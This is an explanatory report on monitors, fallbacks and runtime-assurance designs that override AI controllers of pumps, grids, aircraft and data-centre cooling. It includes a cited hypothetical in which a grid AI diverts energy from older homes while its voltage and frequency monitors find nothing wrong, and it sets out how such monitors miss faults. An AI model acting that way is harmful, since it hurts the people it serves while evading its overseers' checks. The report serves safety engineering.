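# Monitoring layers for AI systems that control critical infrastructure: what they check, what they miss, and who checks them

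## AI controllers in physical infrastructure and the layers that watch them

A monitoring layer watches an automatic controller as it runs a physical process. When the process nears a stated limit, the layer warns a person, overrides the controller or shuts the equipment down. Engineers used protective devices, such as the spring-loaded safety valve on a steam boiler, long before artificial intelligence (AI). Monitoring has become more pressing because suppliers, and some operators of critical infrastructure (the power, water, transport and similar systems a society depends on), now want AI systems to choose the settings of pumps, turbines and grid switches. Safety depends more on the protections around a controller that learned its behaviour from data, because engineers cannot read it line by line as they can a conventional pump program.

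*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, compares the consequences of AI failures at banks and utilities. A bank customer may get an unneeded fraud alert when an AI model fails, whereas the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility may cut off power or water.

### The control loop

Engineers usually describe the automatic control of a physical process as a loop. In the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the loop has a sensor, a controller and one or more actuators. The sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to the controller, which compares it with a target value, the setpoint, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, a breaker or a motor, carries out the command and so changes the process,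 which engineers also call the plant. The sensor then measures the changed plant, and the loop repeats.

In an invented example, a tank supplies a town with drinking water. The tank is the plant, and it overflows when the water reaches 10 m. The sensor is a level gauge that is accurate to within 0.2 m. The actuators are the inlet pumps, which raise the level by 0.10 m a minute at full power. They take 4 minutes to stop after a stop command, and in the worst case they deliver water at the full rate until then. The controller is an AI system that reads the gauge once a minute and chooses the pump settings based on the level, the expected demand and the price of electricity. The water company wants it to fill the tank when power is cheap, without spilling water or leaving the town short.

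From 6 m, full pumping would take 40 minutes to bring the water to the brim at 10 m, which gives almost anyone enough time to respond. From 9.5 m it would take five minutes, and stopping the pumps takes four. If the gauge shows 9.5 m but reads 0.2 m too low, the true level is 9.7 m and the water will reach the brim in three minutes, before the pumps can stop. The fill rate, the stopping time and the gauge error therefore determine how far below 10 m a monitor has to act.

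NIST distinguishes three ways of running such a system. In a closed loop, the measured output feeds back into the controller's next command, as at the reservoir. In an open loop, the equipment follows established settings; for example, the pumps run from midnight to four whatever the gauge shows. In manual mode, people do all the controlling. Loops can nest, with one supplying the setpoint for another. An outer loop might set how much water should flow into the tank over the next hour, while an inner loop adjusts the motors many times a second to produce that flow. It matters whether the AI runs the outer loop or the inner one.

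Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that measure and control physical processes, as opposed to the information technology used in offices. According to NIST, OT is used in all sixteen sectors that the US government counts as critical infrastructure, from dams to hospitals. Operators read the state of the plant and change setpoints through screens called human-machine interfaces.

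### Where AI sits in the Purdue levels

Engineers commonly sort the computers at an industrial site with the Purdue Model, a hierarchy that runs from the devices touching the physical process (Level 0) up to the business networks (Levels 4 and 5). In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which lists AI uses for each level. The last column of the table below adds the reservoir.

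| Level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA lists | At the reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | A source of data for training models or for spotting significant deviations | Level gauge, inlet pumps |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers) and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing loads and maintaining a known safe state | The computer that commands the pumps |
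| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems and operators' screens | Models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators | The control-room display for the site |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that store and analyse operating history | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators | Records of past levels and pump hours |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate computing | AI agents and large language models for business processes; joint analysis of OT and office data | Planning and purchasing |

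CISA describes these as examples of "established and potential" applications, so the table shows where AI might be used but doesn't count installations. CISA says predictive models typically belong to Levels 0 to 3, and large language models (the technology behind chatbots) to Levels 4 and 5, possibly working on data exported from the plant. In almost every entry, the AI reads data and informs somebody. The Level 1 models that balance loads or maintain a safe state come closest to acting on equipment.

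The reservoir's AI controller would therefore sit low in the hierarchy and have more authority than most of CISA's examples. It doesn't have to be a language model. According to CISA's guidance, large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

### Degrees of authority, and how far each is in use

An AI system with advisory authority recommends actions, and a person decides whether to take them. At a reservoir, it might suggest that filling start at 2 a.m., and the operator on shift would choose whether to start the pumps. An AI with authority over setpoints chooses the target itself, such as a water level of 8 m by dawn, and a conventional controller runs the pumps to reach it. An AI with direct authority sends commands to the pumps itself.

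CISA makes a coarser distinction between passive AI, whose recommendations people can review, and active AI, which influences control directly. It urges caution with active AI because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Suppliers often call these two types "open-loop" and "closed-loop" AI, terms that can be confused with NIST's. Suppliers call an AI open-loop if its advice passes through a person, even when the plant itself runs under ordinary closed-loop control.

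General surveys of AI use reveal little about AI controllers in physical infrastructure or how they are monitored. data.europa.eu, the European Union's data portal, reports that 20.0% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, with relatively high use among electricity and other utilities. But the figure covers any use of AI. According to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, which reports the same data from the EU statistics agency Eurostat, the most common activity was analysing written language, at 11.8% of firms with ten or more employees, followed by creating images, video or audio, at 9.5%. A water company that uses a language model to sort customers' letters would count as an AI user even if no AI controlled its pumps.

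The evidence is strongest for AI that advises and analyses. RAND, a US research organisation, reports that grid operators in the United States and elsewhere have started to use AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults and predict swings in supply and demand. (RAND's "isolate" could mean locating a fault or opening the switches around it, and only the latter is control.) Makers of control systems also sell advisory tools. Honeywell released one for control-room operators in April 2026, after pilots at the oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reports that predictions in those pilots came on average 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have. The figure appears to be Honeywell's own, and it doesn't show how many of the predictions were wrong. The pilots are still evidence that two large companies tried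 the tool. Emerson, a competing supplier, describes AI of this sort in *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* as decision support that "does not control the process directly".

The clearest cases of AI that changes settings by itself are in buildings. RAND studied one application that automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings, and another that moves electricity use to cheaper hours, such as by running a washing machine in the evening. Both have started to come online in recent years. RAND's figures for their benefits come from a model of a single very cold week in Europe. The heating and cooling system more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Shifting demand improved reserves but had little effect on prices. A third application, automatic control of wind-farm turbines, saved almost nothing. These results offer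 little guidance for reservoirs, because an overflowing tank is a far more serious failure than an office that is cold for an hour.

There is little public evidence of AI acting directly on utility equipment. Emerson's *From Cloud to Control Layer* quotes an article by Rick Kephart in which AI is "struggling to take hold" in the control layer, and adds that many organisations remain very hesitant to let it in. This is telling because Emerson has a strong commercial reason to claim the opposite. Ahmed Wafi of Schneider Electric, another supplier, recommends starting with advice that engineers review and then moving to autonomous control one loop at a time, as POWER Magazine's *Fewer People, Older Assets, Higher Stakes* reports. His proposal suggests that most plants have not yet reached autonomous control.

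Other prominent examples fall short of AI control. POWER Magazine's *No Boots on Deck?* presents Yggdrasil, an oil and gas development more than 150 km off the Norwegian coast, as a proving ground for autonomous operation, but it describes remote operation from a control room on shore and stresses that human operators keep final authority. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US energy department's Genesis Mission funds AI tools for managing the grid and supporting its operators in real time, but funding does not show that the tools are in use. In nuclear power, Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, describes the first US experiment in which engineers adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time. A fixed program can do that without any AI. Since even this step was first demonstrated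 experimentally in 2026, AI control of commercial reactors in the United States is presumably some way off.

Operators may also acquire AI without deciding to hand over control, for example when a routine replacement part has a model built in. CISA notes that some OT devices now include AI, such as models that predict changes in a grid's frequency, and it expects more devices to include AI that can modify control.

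Pendleton and colleagues write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. This fits the other evidence on forecasting and advice, but it is not a finding that AI already controls grid equipment directly. Outsiders seem to have no reliable count of either kind of use. RAND urges regulators to require power companies to report any use of AI in the electric system, which suggests that no general reporting requirement exists yet.

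The number of AI systems may matter as well as their authority. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid while increasing the number of grid operators equipped with AI. Performance held up "until a critical mass of AI-enabled operators begins to take hold", then slipped. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to interpret what their neighbours were doing. It is unknown whether a real grid would behave this way, but the result is a reason not to judge each controller solely by its own record.

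### The protective layers

Suppose the AI runs the reservoir's pumps directly and one night keeps them at full power while the water level rises. Several layers may be in place to keep that mistake from flooding a road. Their order varies from plant to plant, but they are easiest to explain from the controller outwards.

The controller itself can contain limits. A few lines of ordinary code might block any command for full pumping once the gauge passes a certain level, whatever the AI has computed. This is easy to add and catches obvious errors. But the limit usually runs on the same computer as the AI and uses the same gauge, so both fail if the computer freezes or the gauge sticks at 7 m.

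A monitor and a fallback controller sit outside the AI controller, preferably on separate hardware. The monitor reads signals while the AI controller runs and checks whether a stated condition holds. At the reservoir, the condition might be that the water will stay below the brim even if the pumps carry out the AI's latest command. If the condition fails, the monitor switches the pumps from the AI to the fallback, a simpler controller that engineers can verify much more thoroughly. The fallback could be the rule that waterworks used before AI, which turns the pumps on when the tank is low and off when it is high. The town keeps its water, but the company pays more for electricity that night. Engineers call this combination of an unverified controller, a monitor and a fallback "runtime assurance". CISA recommends a similar approach, asking operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI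 control.

Another layer is an alarm that only alerts the operator, who then has to look at the screen, work out what is happening and stop the pumps. NIST considers human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations, and an operator has information that no gauge provides, such as a phone call about water running down the street. But NIST also acknowledges that people may be unable to meet tight timing requirements reliably. At the reservoir, the pumps' 4 minutes start only after the operator acts.

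If nobody acts, a safety instrumented system may intervene. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and its only task is to bring the plant to a safe state, a condition in which a particular hazard cannot occur. Here it could consist of a float switch near the top of the tank, a relay that cuts power to the pumps, and a valve that closes the inlet. Its logic is deliberately simple and ignores electricity prices and the town's demand for water. The resulting state is safe only with respect to that hazard. A tank with its pumps stopped and its inlet closed will not overflow, but it can run dry. Some plants have no such system, and NIST writes only that some critical processes may include safety systems.

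The last layer consists of physical devices. A relief valve opens when pressure overcomes its spring, and an overflow pipe carries water off once the level reaches the pipe's mouth. These devices need no software or electricity, and no error in the AI's output can switch them off. But they can still fail, and an overflow pipe that is too narrow for the full inflow or blocked by a bird's nest will not protect the tank. Any treated water that leaves through the pipe is also wasted.

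The fallback arrangement, the operator's alarm and the safety instrumented system are monitoring layers in the strict sense, because each connects a monitor to a warning, an override or a shutdown. The overflow pipe monitors nothing, but it determines how much damage follows when the monitors fail. A plant with all these protections may be less safe than you would expect from their number, because a single faulty gauge can cause the controller's internal limit, the monitor and the alarm to fail at once.

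### Monitors, tests, audits and logs

"Monitoring" usually has a broader meaning than this. In the typical monitoring system NIST describes, sensor values go to a station where a human analyses them, and the system generally has no direct connection to any actuator. CISA's advice on monitoring includes dashboards, audit trails and regular performance reviews. These measures are useful, but most of them could not stop a pump in time.

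In a pre-deployment test, engineers run the AI against a simulated reservoir, then perhaps against real control hardware connected to simulated water. CISA advises them to move to the live plant only after sufficient testing elsewhere. A test might show that the AI kept the water below the brim on ten thousand simulated nights, but it offers much less assurance about a night unlike any of them. The results also become less informative over time, because a model can become less accurate as demand or equipment changes, which CISA calls model drift.

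A log records the water level, the AI's command and the time, minute by minute. CISA asks operators to log AI decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can later establish who or what gave an order. In an audit, people periodically examine logs, documents and working practices. If somebody switched off the reservoir's monitor in March and never switched it back on, an auditor might not discover this until June, too late to prevent a flood in April.

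The runtime monitor checks each reading as it arrives, while there is still time to stop the pumps. It tests only whether the signals it receives meet a stated condition. RAND warns that an AI system might divert energy away from older, less efficient homes to maximise the grid's performance. A monitor that checked only voltage and frequency could find every value within its limits while those homes went cold.

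Anyone who depends on the reservoir therefore has three questions to ask about its monitoring layer. The first is whether it checks for the safe and steady supply the town wants, or only for a water level that an engineer specified. The second is what can go wrong in the tank, the gauge or the pumps without triggering it. The third is who checks the monitor, and whether they answer to the company that runs the pumps.

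## How a monitor turns readings into an intervention

### Fixed limits

The simplest monitor compares one reading with one threshold. At the reservoir, it reads the level gauge once a minute and stops the pumps if the reading has reached the threshold. The threshold is calculated from the fill rate, the time the pumps take to stop, the gauge error and the time between readings.

Suppose the gauge shows a level just under the threshold. The monitor leaves the pumps running, and a minute passes before the next reading. Then it sends the stop command, and the pumps may go on delivering water at the full rate for 4 more minutes. That makes 5 minutes at 0.10 m a minute, or 0.5 m of extra water. The gauge may also read 0.2 m too low. Subtracting both from the height of the brim gives the highest threshold that still prevents a spill:

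10 − 0.10 × (1 + 4) − 0.2 = 9.3 m

The threshold is right only if the numbers used to calculate it are right. If the company installs larger pumps that can raise the level by 0.15 m a minute, it has to lower the threshold to 10 − 0.15 × (1 + 4) − 0.2 = 9.05 m. If nobody changes the old setting of 9.3 m, the true level could be 9.5 m at the last reading before the monitor acts, and another 0.75 m of water would follow, of which 0.25 m would overflow.

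The lower threshold removes the top 0.25 m of usable storage. In a tank with a floor area of 200 square metres, that is 50 cubic metres, or a day's water for about 330 people who use 150 litres each. The company loses this storage every night, even when nothing goes wrong. It could recover half of it by reading the gauge every ten seconds instead of every minute, which would raise the threshold to about 9.18 m.

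Slagel, White and colleagues size a safety buffer for drones in much the same way in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. Inside an inner circle, the drone may follow any path that an AI system generates. If it enters the warning ring around that circle, a trusted controller takes over and turns it back. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance the drone covers at top speed between two checks, plus twice its turning radius. A drone with a top speed of 20 metres a second, a check every half second and a turning radius of 50 m would need a ring at least 110 m wide. As at the reservoir, slower checks and responses leave the AI less room.

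### Rules over time

A fixed limit looks at each reading by itself, but some faults only become visible over a longer stretch. After the monitor has stopped the pumps, for instance, an inlet valve that has not quite closed could keep the tank nearly full for hours. Engineers can write rules about such stretches in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how signals behave over time. With L for the gauge reading in metres, one rule for the reservoir is:

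□ ( L ≥ 9.3 → ◇[0,30] L ≤ 9.0 )

The square means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond with its brackets means "at some moment within the next 30 minutes". Together, they mean that whenever the gauge shows 9.3 m or more, it must show 9.0 m or less at some moment in the next 30 minutes. A monitor can check this with a timer that starts when the reading reaches 9.3 m and clears when it falls to 9.0 m. If the timer passes 30 minutes, the monitor raises an alarm.

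The same rule can also yield a signed margin, which shows how far the signal is from breaking or satisfying it. Suppose the reading peaks at 9.5 m and then drops to 8.8 m within half an hour. The water got 0.2 m below the required 9.0 m, so the margin at the peak is +0.2 m. If the lowest reading in that half hour is 9.1 m, the margin is −0.1 m and the rule has failed. The margin for "at some moment" is the best value in the time window, and the margin for "always" is the worst value over the whole night. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) likewise judge a predicted path by the lowest margin anywhere along it.

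The margin is useful because it changes before the rule is broken. If it shrinks from 0.4 m to 0.1 m over a few weeks, an operator can look at the valve before any alarm sounds. When a rule has a time window, a violation may not be detectable until the window ends, so the timer would find the leaking valve but would be no use against a flood five minutes away. A rule with no deadline, such as "somebody eventually refills the tank", can never fail on a finite record.

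### Predicting whether there is still a way out

For a fast hazard, the monitor has to predict what will happen next. Hobbs and colleagues describe an example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on the F-16 fighter in 2014. While the pilot flies, Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain plus a buffer. The pilot keeps control until the escape path no longer clears the buffer, at which point the system flies the manoeuvre itself.

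In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The aircraft's monitor, Auto GCAS, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller was human, but the monitor would have done the same with a neural network at the controls, because it uses only data on the aircraft's state and the terrain.

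Such a monitor should act late, because pilots will not accept a system that takes over when they are flying low on purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded from these tests that an Auto GCAS intervention does not count as a nuisance if it comes with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

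A pull-up follows a fairly predictable path, but when a hazard depends on things that nobody can predict exactly, a monitor can estimate its probability instead. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous plane approaching a runway with vehicles on it. The plane's cameras are imperfect, and the vehicles may not move out of the way. The monitor estimates the probability that the plane will come too close to a vehicle within a set number of steps, and raises an alarm if that probability exceeds a threshold.

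Skurka and colleagues make the estimate with a hidden Markov model, which has states that the monitor cannot see directly, the probabilities of moving between them, and the probabilities of the sensor readings in each. Data rarely determine these probabilities exactly, so each transition between states gets a range, and the monitor uses the values within the ranges that make the risk highest. If records put the chance of a sudden drop in the town's water demand between 1% and 4%, such a monitor would use 4% whenever the drop would raise the risk of a flood. This caution is sensible, but Skurka and colleagues assume that engineers already know the possible states and transitions, and the ranges don't cover an event that the engineers left out.

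### Inputs unlike the training data

A controller that learned from data can go wrong when its inputs are unlike any in its training data. The reservoir's AI might have been trained on data from three ordinary years and then have to handle a burst main during a heatwave. Its predictions could become worthless even if every individual reading stayed within its limits.

One way to detect this is to train several neural networks on the same data and compare their outputs. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) did so for the cooling plants of two commercial facilities in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. (Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results, in this case low energy use.) Their networks had the same structure, but each started with different random weights and received the data in a different order. The outputs of such networks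 tend to be similar for situations that are common in the data and to differ elsewhere.

Luo and colleagues turned the disagreement into a safety allowance. For every setting the AI considers, the networks predict quantities such as water temperature, and the system adds a multiple of the spread of the predictions to their average. It drops any setting whose total breaks a limit. At the reservoir, with a limit of 9.3 m and a multiple of two, a setting with an average prediction of 9.1 m and a spread of 0.05 m would pass, since the total is 9.2 m. If the spread were 0.15 m, the total would be 9.4 m and the system would drop the setting.

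The method can fail because networks can agree and still be wrong, as Luo and colleagues found. The old rule-based controller had hardly ever varied some of its settings, so the record showed little about what those settings did. The model often predicted from the sensor readings alone, without using the settings, and still scored well on past data. Several networks trained on that record could easily share the fault, and a monitor that relied on their agreement would let bad commands through. The team found the problem by changing a setting slightly, such as a water temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and comparing the predicted change in energy use with the change that engineers expected. Disagreement is a good reason to distrust a prediction, but agreement is much weaker evidence that a prediction is right, so relying on agreement alone would be unwise.

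### The recoverable set and the switching rule

Runtime assurance, the combination of an unverified controller, a monitor and a fallback, needs a more definite boundary than a spread of opinions. Hobbs and colleagues start from two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which the plant is currently within its limits. The smaller safe set, which could more plainly be called the recoverable set, contains the states from which the plant will stay within those limits under a given controller, here the fallback. Their example is a car traveling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes can stop it in time.

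In the simplest mathematical version, the car is a distance d from the wall, moves towards it at speed v and can brake at a rate of at most 1. It needs v²/2 to stop, so it can recover only if v ≤ √(2d). Quadrupling the distance therefore only doubles the highest recoverable speed, for example from 2 at a distance of 2 to 4 at a distance of 8.

The reservoir has the same structure. When the pumps are at full power, the level can rise by up to 0.4 m while they stop, so the fallback can prevent a spill only if the true level is 9.6 m or below. Between 9.6 m and 10 m, the water is still in the tank, but a flood may already be unavoidable if the pumps are running. If the pumps are stopped and the inlet is closed, 9.8 m is safe. Whether a spill can still be prevented therefore depends on the pumps as well as the water level, and a monitor that reads only the gauge must be designed for pumps at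 full power.

At every check, the monitor applies the switching rule by calculating what state the AI's proposed command would put the plant in by the next check. If that state is in the recoverable set, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, it sends the plant the fallback's command instead. Suppose the AI proposes another minute of full pumping. The monitor adds 0.2 m to the reading for the gauge and 0.10 m for the minute of pumping. The total may not exceed 9.6 m, so the monitor accepts the command only up to a reading of 9.3 m. The fixed threshold is the result of applying the same rule in advance to the most dangerous command.

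A monitor that checks the actual command can sometimes allow a higher level. If the pumps have settled at half speed, and engineers have established that they never deliver more than half the full flow while stopping, the limit for another minute at half speed is 10 − 0.05 × 5 − 0.2 = 9.55 m. A single threshold for all commands would leave 0.25 m of that storage unused.

The argument that this keeps the tank from overflowing is that the plant never leaves the recoverable set. The plant starts there, and every command the monitor accepts leads to another state in the set. When the monitor rejects a command, the fallback takes over from inside the set and, by definition, can keep the plant there. The main attraction of the design is that the water company can retrain the AI every month without repeating the proof, because the argument does not depend on how the AI works. Hobbs and colleagues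 add that engineers should still have some confidence in the main controller before they connect it.

But the proof depends on an accurate description of the plant. If the real pumps fill the tank faster than the pumps in the model, the calculated set includes states from which recovery is impossible, and the guarantee no longer holds. Engineers can allow for errors by assuming a range of behaviour, as they did with the 0.2 m for the gauge, but each allowance makes the set smaller.

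### Switching, correcting and blocking

A monitor can replace an unacceptable command, adjust it, or prevent the controller from choosing it.

The Simplex architecture replaces the complex controller's command with the fallback's. A simple controller that engineers understand guards a complex one that they don't. Slagel and colleagues trace the idea to work from the 1990s and to Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Hobbs and colleagues report that ASTM, a standards organisation, based the first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft on this design. It also suits the reservoir, especially if the pumps have only one speed. Its drawback is that interventions are abrupt. A car that can intervene only by braking as hard as possible will be safe but uncomfortable to ride in, and repeated switching can wear out valves and motors.

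A filter corrects the command as little as it can. The usual tool is a control barrier function, written h, which measures the margin left before the plant reaches the edge of the recoverable set. It is positive inside the set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter permits a command only if it satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The left-hand side is the rate at which the margin would change under that command. On the right, α is a function that the engineer chooses, which must be zero when h is zero and grow as h grows. When the margin is large, the right-hand side is well below zero, so the command may shrink the margin quickly. At the edge, the right-hand side is zero, so the margin may not shrink further and the plant cannot cross it. Among the commands that pass, the filter sends the one closest to what the AI requested.

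At the reservoir, let the margin h be 9.3 m minus the gauge reading, and let α(h) be 0.1 × h per minute. Water rising at a rate r shrinks the margin at the same rate, so the inequality becomes r ≤ 0.1 × h. At a reading of 8.3 m the margin is 1 m, and the AI may pump at its full 0.10 m a minute. At 8.8 m it may pump at half that rate, and at 9.2 m at a tenth. The pumps slow gradually, but going from 8.3 m to 9.2 m takes about 23 minutes, compared with 9 at full power. If the engineer chooses α(h) = h instead, the AI keeps full power up to 9.2 m, and the filter then cuts the pumping rate much more sharply.

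The inequality assumes that the pumps respond at once, but the real ones take 4 minutes. Measuring h up to 9.3 m instead of up to the brim allows for this delay. Some available command must also always satisfy the inequality. For a tank, "stop pumping" will do. Guaranteeing such a command is much harder for an aircraft or a walking robot, and Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large enough set the key challenge of the method.

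Researchers have proposed corrections of this sort for the cooling systems that keep computers in data centres from overheating. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes a mechanism that replaces an unsafe setting with the nearest safe one. Engineers test candidate controllers beforehand in a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the real facility. There is some evidence for correcting commands rather than relying on good training. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), describes a cooling controller that first learned to imitate an existing one and then had its actions corrected. It broke temperature limits far less often than a controller that was merely penalised for violations during training. The result doesn't show how much the correction achieved by itself, because the better controller had also learned by imitation.

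A shield blocks unsafe actions and lets the controller choose among the rest. In reinforcement learning, the term often refers to a runtime assurance mechanism that already operates during training, while the system learns by trying out actions. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues built works in a similar way once it is running. Every five minutes it generates about 100,000 candidate settings that obey the fixed limits on equipment, discards those that the networks predict would break a limit on the results, and chooses from the rest, mainly to keep energy use low.

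Blocking works best when the controller chooses from a list, but it fails if no options remain. Luo and colleagues found that limits that were each reasonable on their own sometimes left no permitted setting. At the reservoir, one rule might forbid pumping above 9.3 m while another forbids leaving the pumps off for more than six hours, because standing water goes stale. On a night of very low demand, both could apply at once. A shield therefore needs a fallback for when every option is blocked, and somebody has to decide in advance which rule to override.

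### Checking recovery while the plant runs

Classic Simplex requires engineers to prove before installation that the fallback is safe. For complicated machines, the proof can be harder than building the fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops this requirement. Its monitor treats the main controller and the fallback as black boxes and checks a complete escape plan at every step.

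In the reservoir example, the AI proposes a minute of full pumping, and the fallback adds what to do afterwards, such as stopping the pumps and leaving them off. The monitor simulates the combined plan. If the water never reaches the brim, the monitor stores the plan and carries out its first command. A minute later the AI proposes another minute of pumping, and this time the simulated water overflows. The monitor rejects the new plan and carries out the next command of the stored one, which is to stop the pumps. It also uses the stored plan if the computer is too slow to finish a simulation, because that plan has already passed.

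Mehmood and colleagues prove that the plant stays safe whatever the two controllers output, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the monitor accepts only plans that are safe indefinitely. Safety now depends on the monitor and the simulation it relies on, rather than on the fallback.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s. The aircraft started evenly spaced on a large circle and flew towards the opposite side at 807 feet a second, so without intervention they would all have met at the centre. The fallback consisted of neural networks from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft, which the team extended to larger groups. With three aircraft and only these networks, two passed within 175 feet of each other, far inside the 500 feet that counts as a near mid-air collision. The team then added the monitor, set to keep aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart,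 and the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone failed again, and with the monitor the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet.

With four aircraft, both versions were safe. The networks alone kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while the monitored version let them come within 1,600 feet and disrupted their intended routes much less. A monitor that checks real escape plans can wait longer before intervening, so it can be both safer and less intrusive.

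These flights were simulated, however, and the monitor made its predictions with the same aircraft model that the experimenters used for the simulation. A half-foot margin between fighter jets is meaningful only if the predictions are exact. In a separate study of seven simulated robots, Mehmood and colleagues had the monitor consider every position the robots could reach given sensor errors or disturbances to their motion. The calculation took about two milliseconds on a laptop for this simple system, but it takes far more computing time for an aircraft with complicated dynamics.

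A reservoir is more like the robots than the jets, because its level changes slowly, a few numbers describe its state, and a minute is plenty of time to simulate the next hour. It is harder for a water company to establish whether its model includes everything that can put water into the reservoir.

### Handing control back

If a monitor never returned control, a single false alarm would shut the AI out permanently. In the simplest arrangement, which engineers call unlatched, the AI regains control as soon as its commands are acceptable again. Black-box Simplex works this way. In a test with twelve simulated robots, the monitor rejected the main controller's commands ten times and switched to stored plans, and all twelve robots reached their destinations without colliding.

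An unlatched monitor at the reservoir could make the pumps start and stop all night. It stops them at 9.3 m, the town draws some water, the reading slips to 9.29 m, and the AI starts pumping again. A latched monitor holds the intervention until the plant meets a separate condition for release. For example, it might stop the pumps at 9.3 m and return control to the AI at 9.0 m. If the town lowers the level by 0.02 m a minute, the pumps stay off for at least 15 minutes. A larger gap between the two levels protects the pumps better but leaves less water in the tank.

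Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is on a path that clears the ground, then returns control to the pilot. In the drone design by Slagel and colleagues, the trusted controller turns the drone towards the centre, and the AI may resume once the drone is back inside the inner circle. Because of the delay between checks, the trusted controller may keep flying for a moment after the drone has entered that circle. Their proof covers this case. For another of their designs, they also prove that the fallback can bring the aircraft back to a state where the AI may take over.

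Other systems require a person to investigate the problem before the AI resumes. This makes sense when the cause is likely to persist. An AI controller that has issued commands that would overfill the tank three times in one night probably has a lasting fault. Returning control automatically was convenient after the first intervention, but now it would probably let the same fault recur.

### Data-centre cooling since 2018

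The best-known industrial example of these layers comes from Google's data centres. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to human operators. Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the AI was now controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. The operators had asked for the change because carrying out the recommendations by hand was too much work.

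Every five minutes, the AI received a snapshot from thousands of sensors at the site. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the AI looked for the one that would use the least energy within its limits. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms around this process, most of which are types of monitoring or intervention that a reservoir could also use.

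The AI estimated its confidence in every possible action and discarded those with low confidence. It then checked the best remaining action against a list of limits the operators had written. When the command reached the site, the local control system checked it against its own limits. While the AI was in charge, the system watched continuously for violations. Any violation triggered an automatic change to a neutral state, made gradually to avoid sudden changes in the cooling. The AI in the cloud and the equipment on site communicated constantly. Conventional rules were available as a fallback, and the operators could override the AI at any time.

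The second check is the most instructive part because it gave the site final authority over commands from a distant computer. The automatic change to a neutral state is a less reassuring model for other plants because a violation triggered it. Servers may survive a few minutes above their preferred temperature, but a full reservoir has no such margin, so its monitor has to act before the water reaches the limit. Gamble and Gao kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed and accepted smaller savings. This has the same aim as calculating a recoverable set, which they do not describe, but it is less precise.

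In a post about its own product, the company reports that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months. The post does not include how often the safety mechanisms intervened. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that Lazic and colleagues criticised the 40% saving claimed for the earlier 2016 system because the claim lacked peer review and others could not reproduce it.

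There is some disagreement about whether the system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning unless a public primary source establishes that it was. Luo and colleagues, some of whom worked at DeepMind and Google, write that their own reinforcement-learning algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres. That supports the label but doesn't quite settle it, since both systems predict the results of many possible settings and pick a good one. Either way, the protection has to deal with wrong predictions.

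Luo and colleagues give the fullest public account of what came next. With Trane Technologies, a supplier of building equipment, they let their AI run the chillers at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The AI and conventional rules controlled the chillers on alternate days for three months at each site. The team excluded data from the two hours after each switch so that one controller's effects would not carry over into the other's results. Energy use was 9% lower under the AI at one site and 13% lower at the other.

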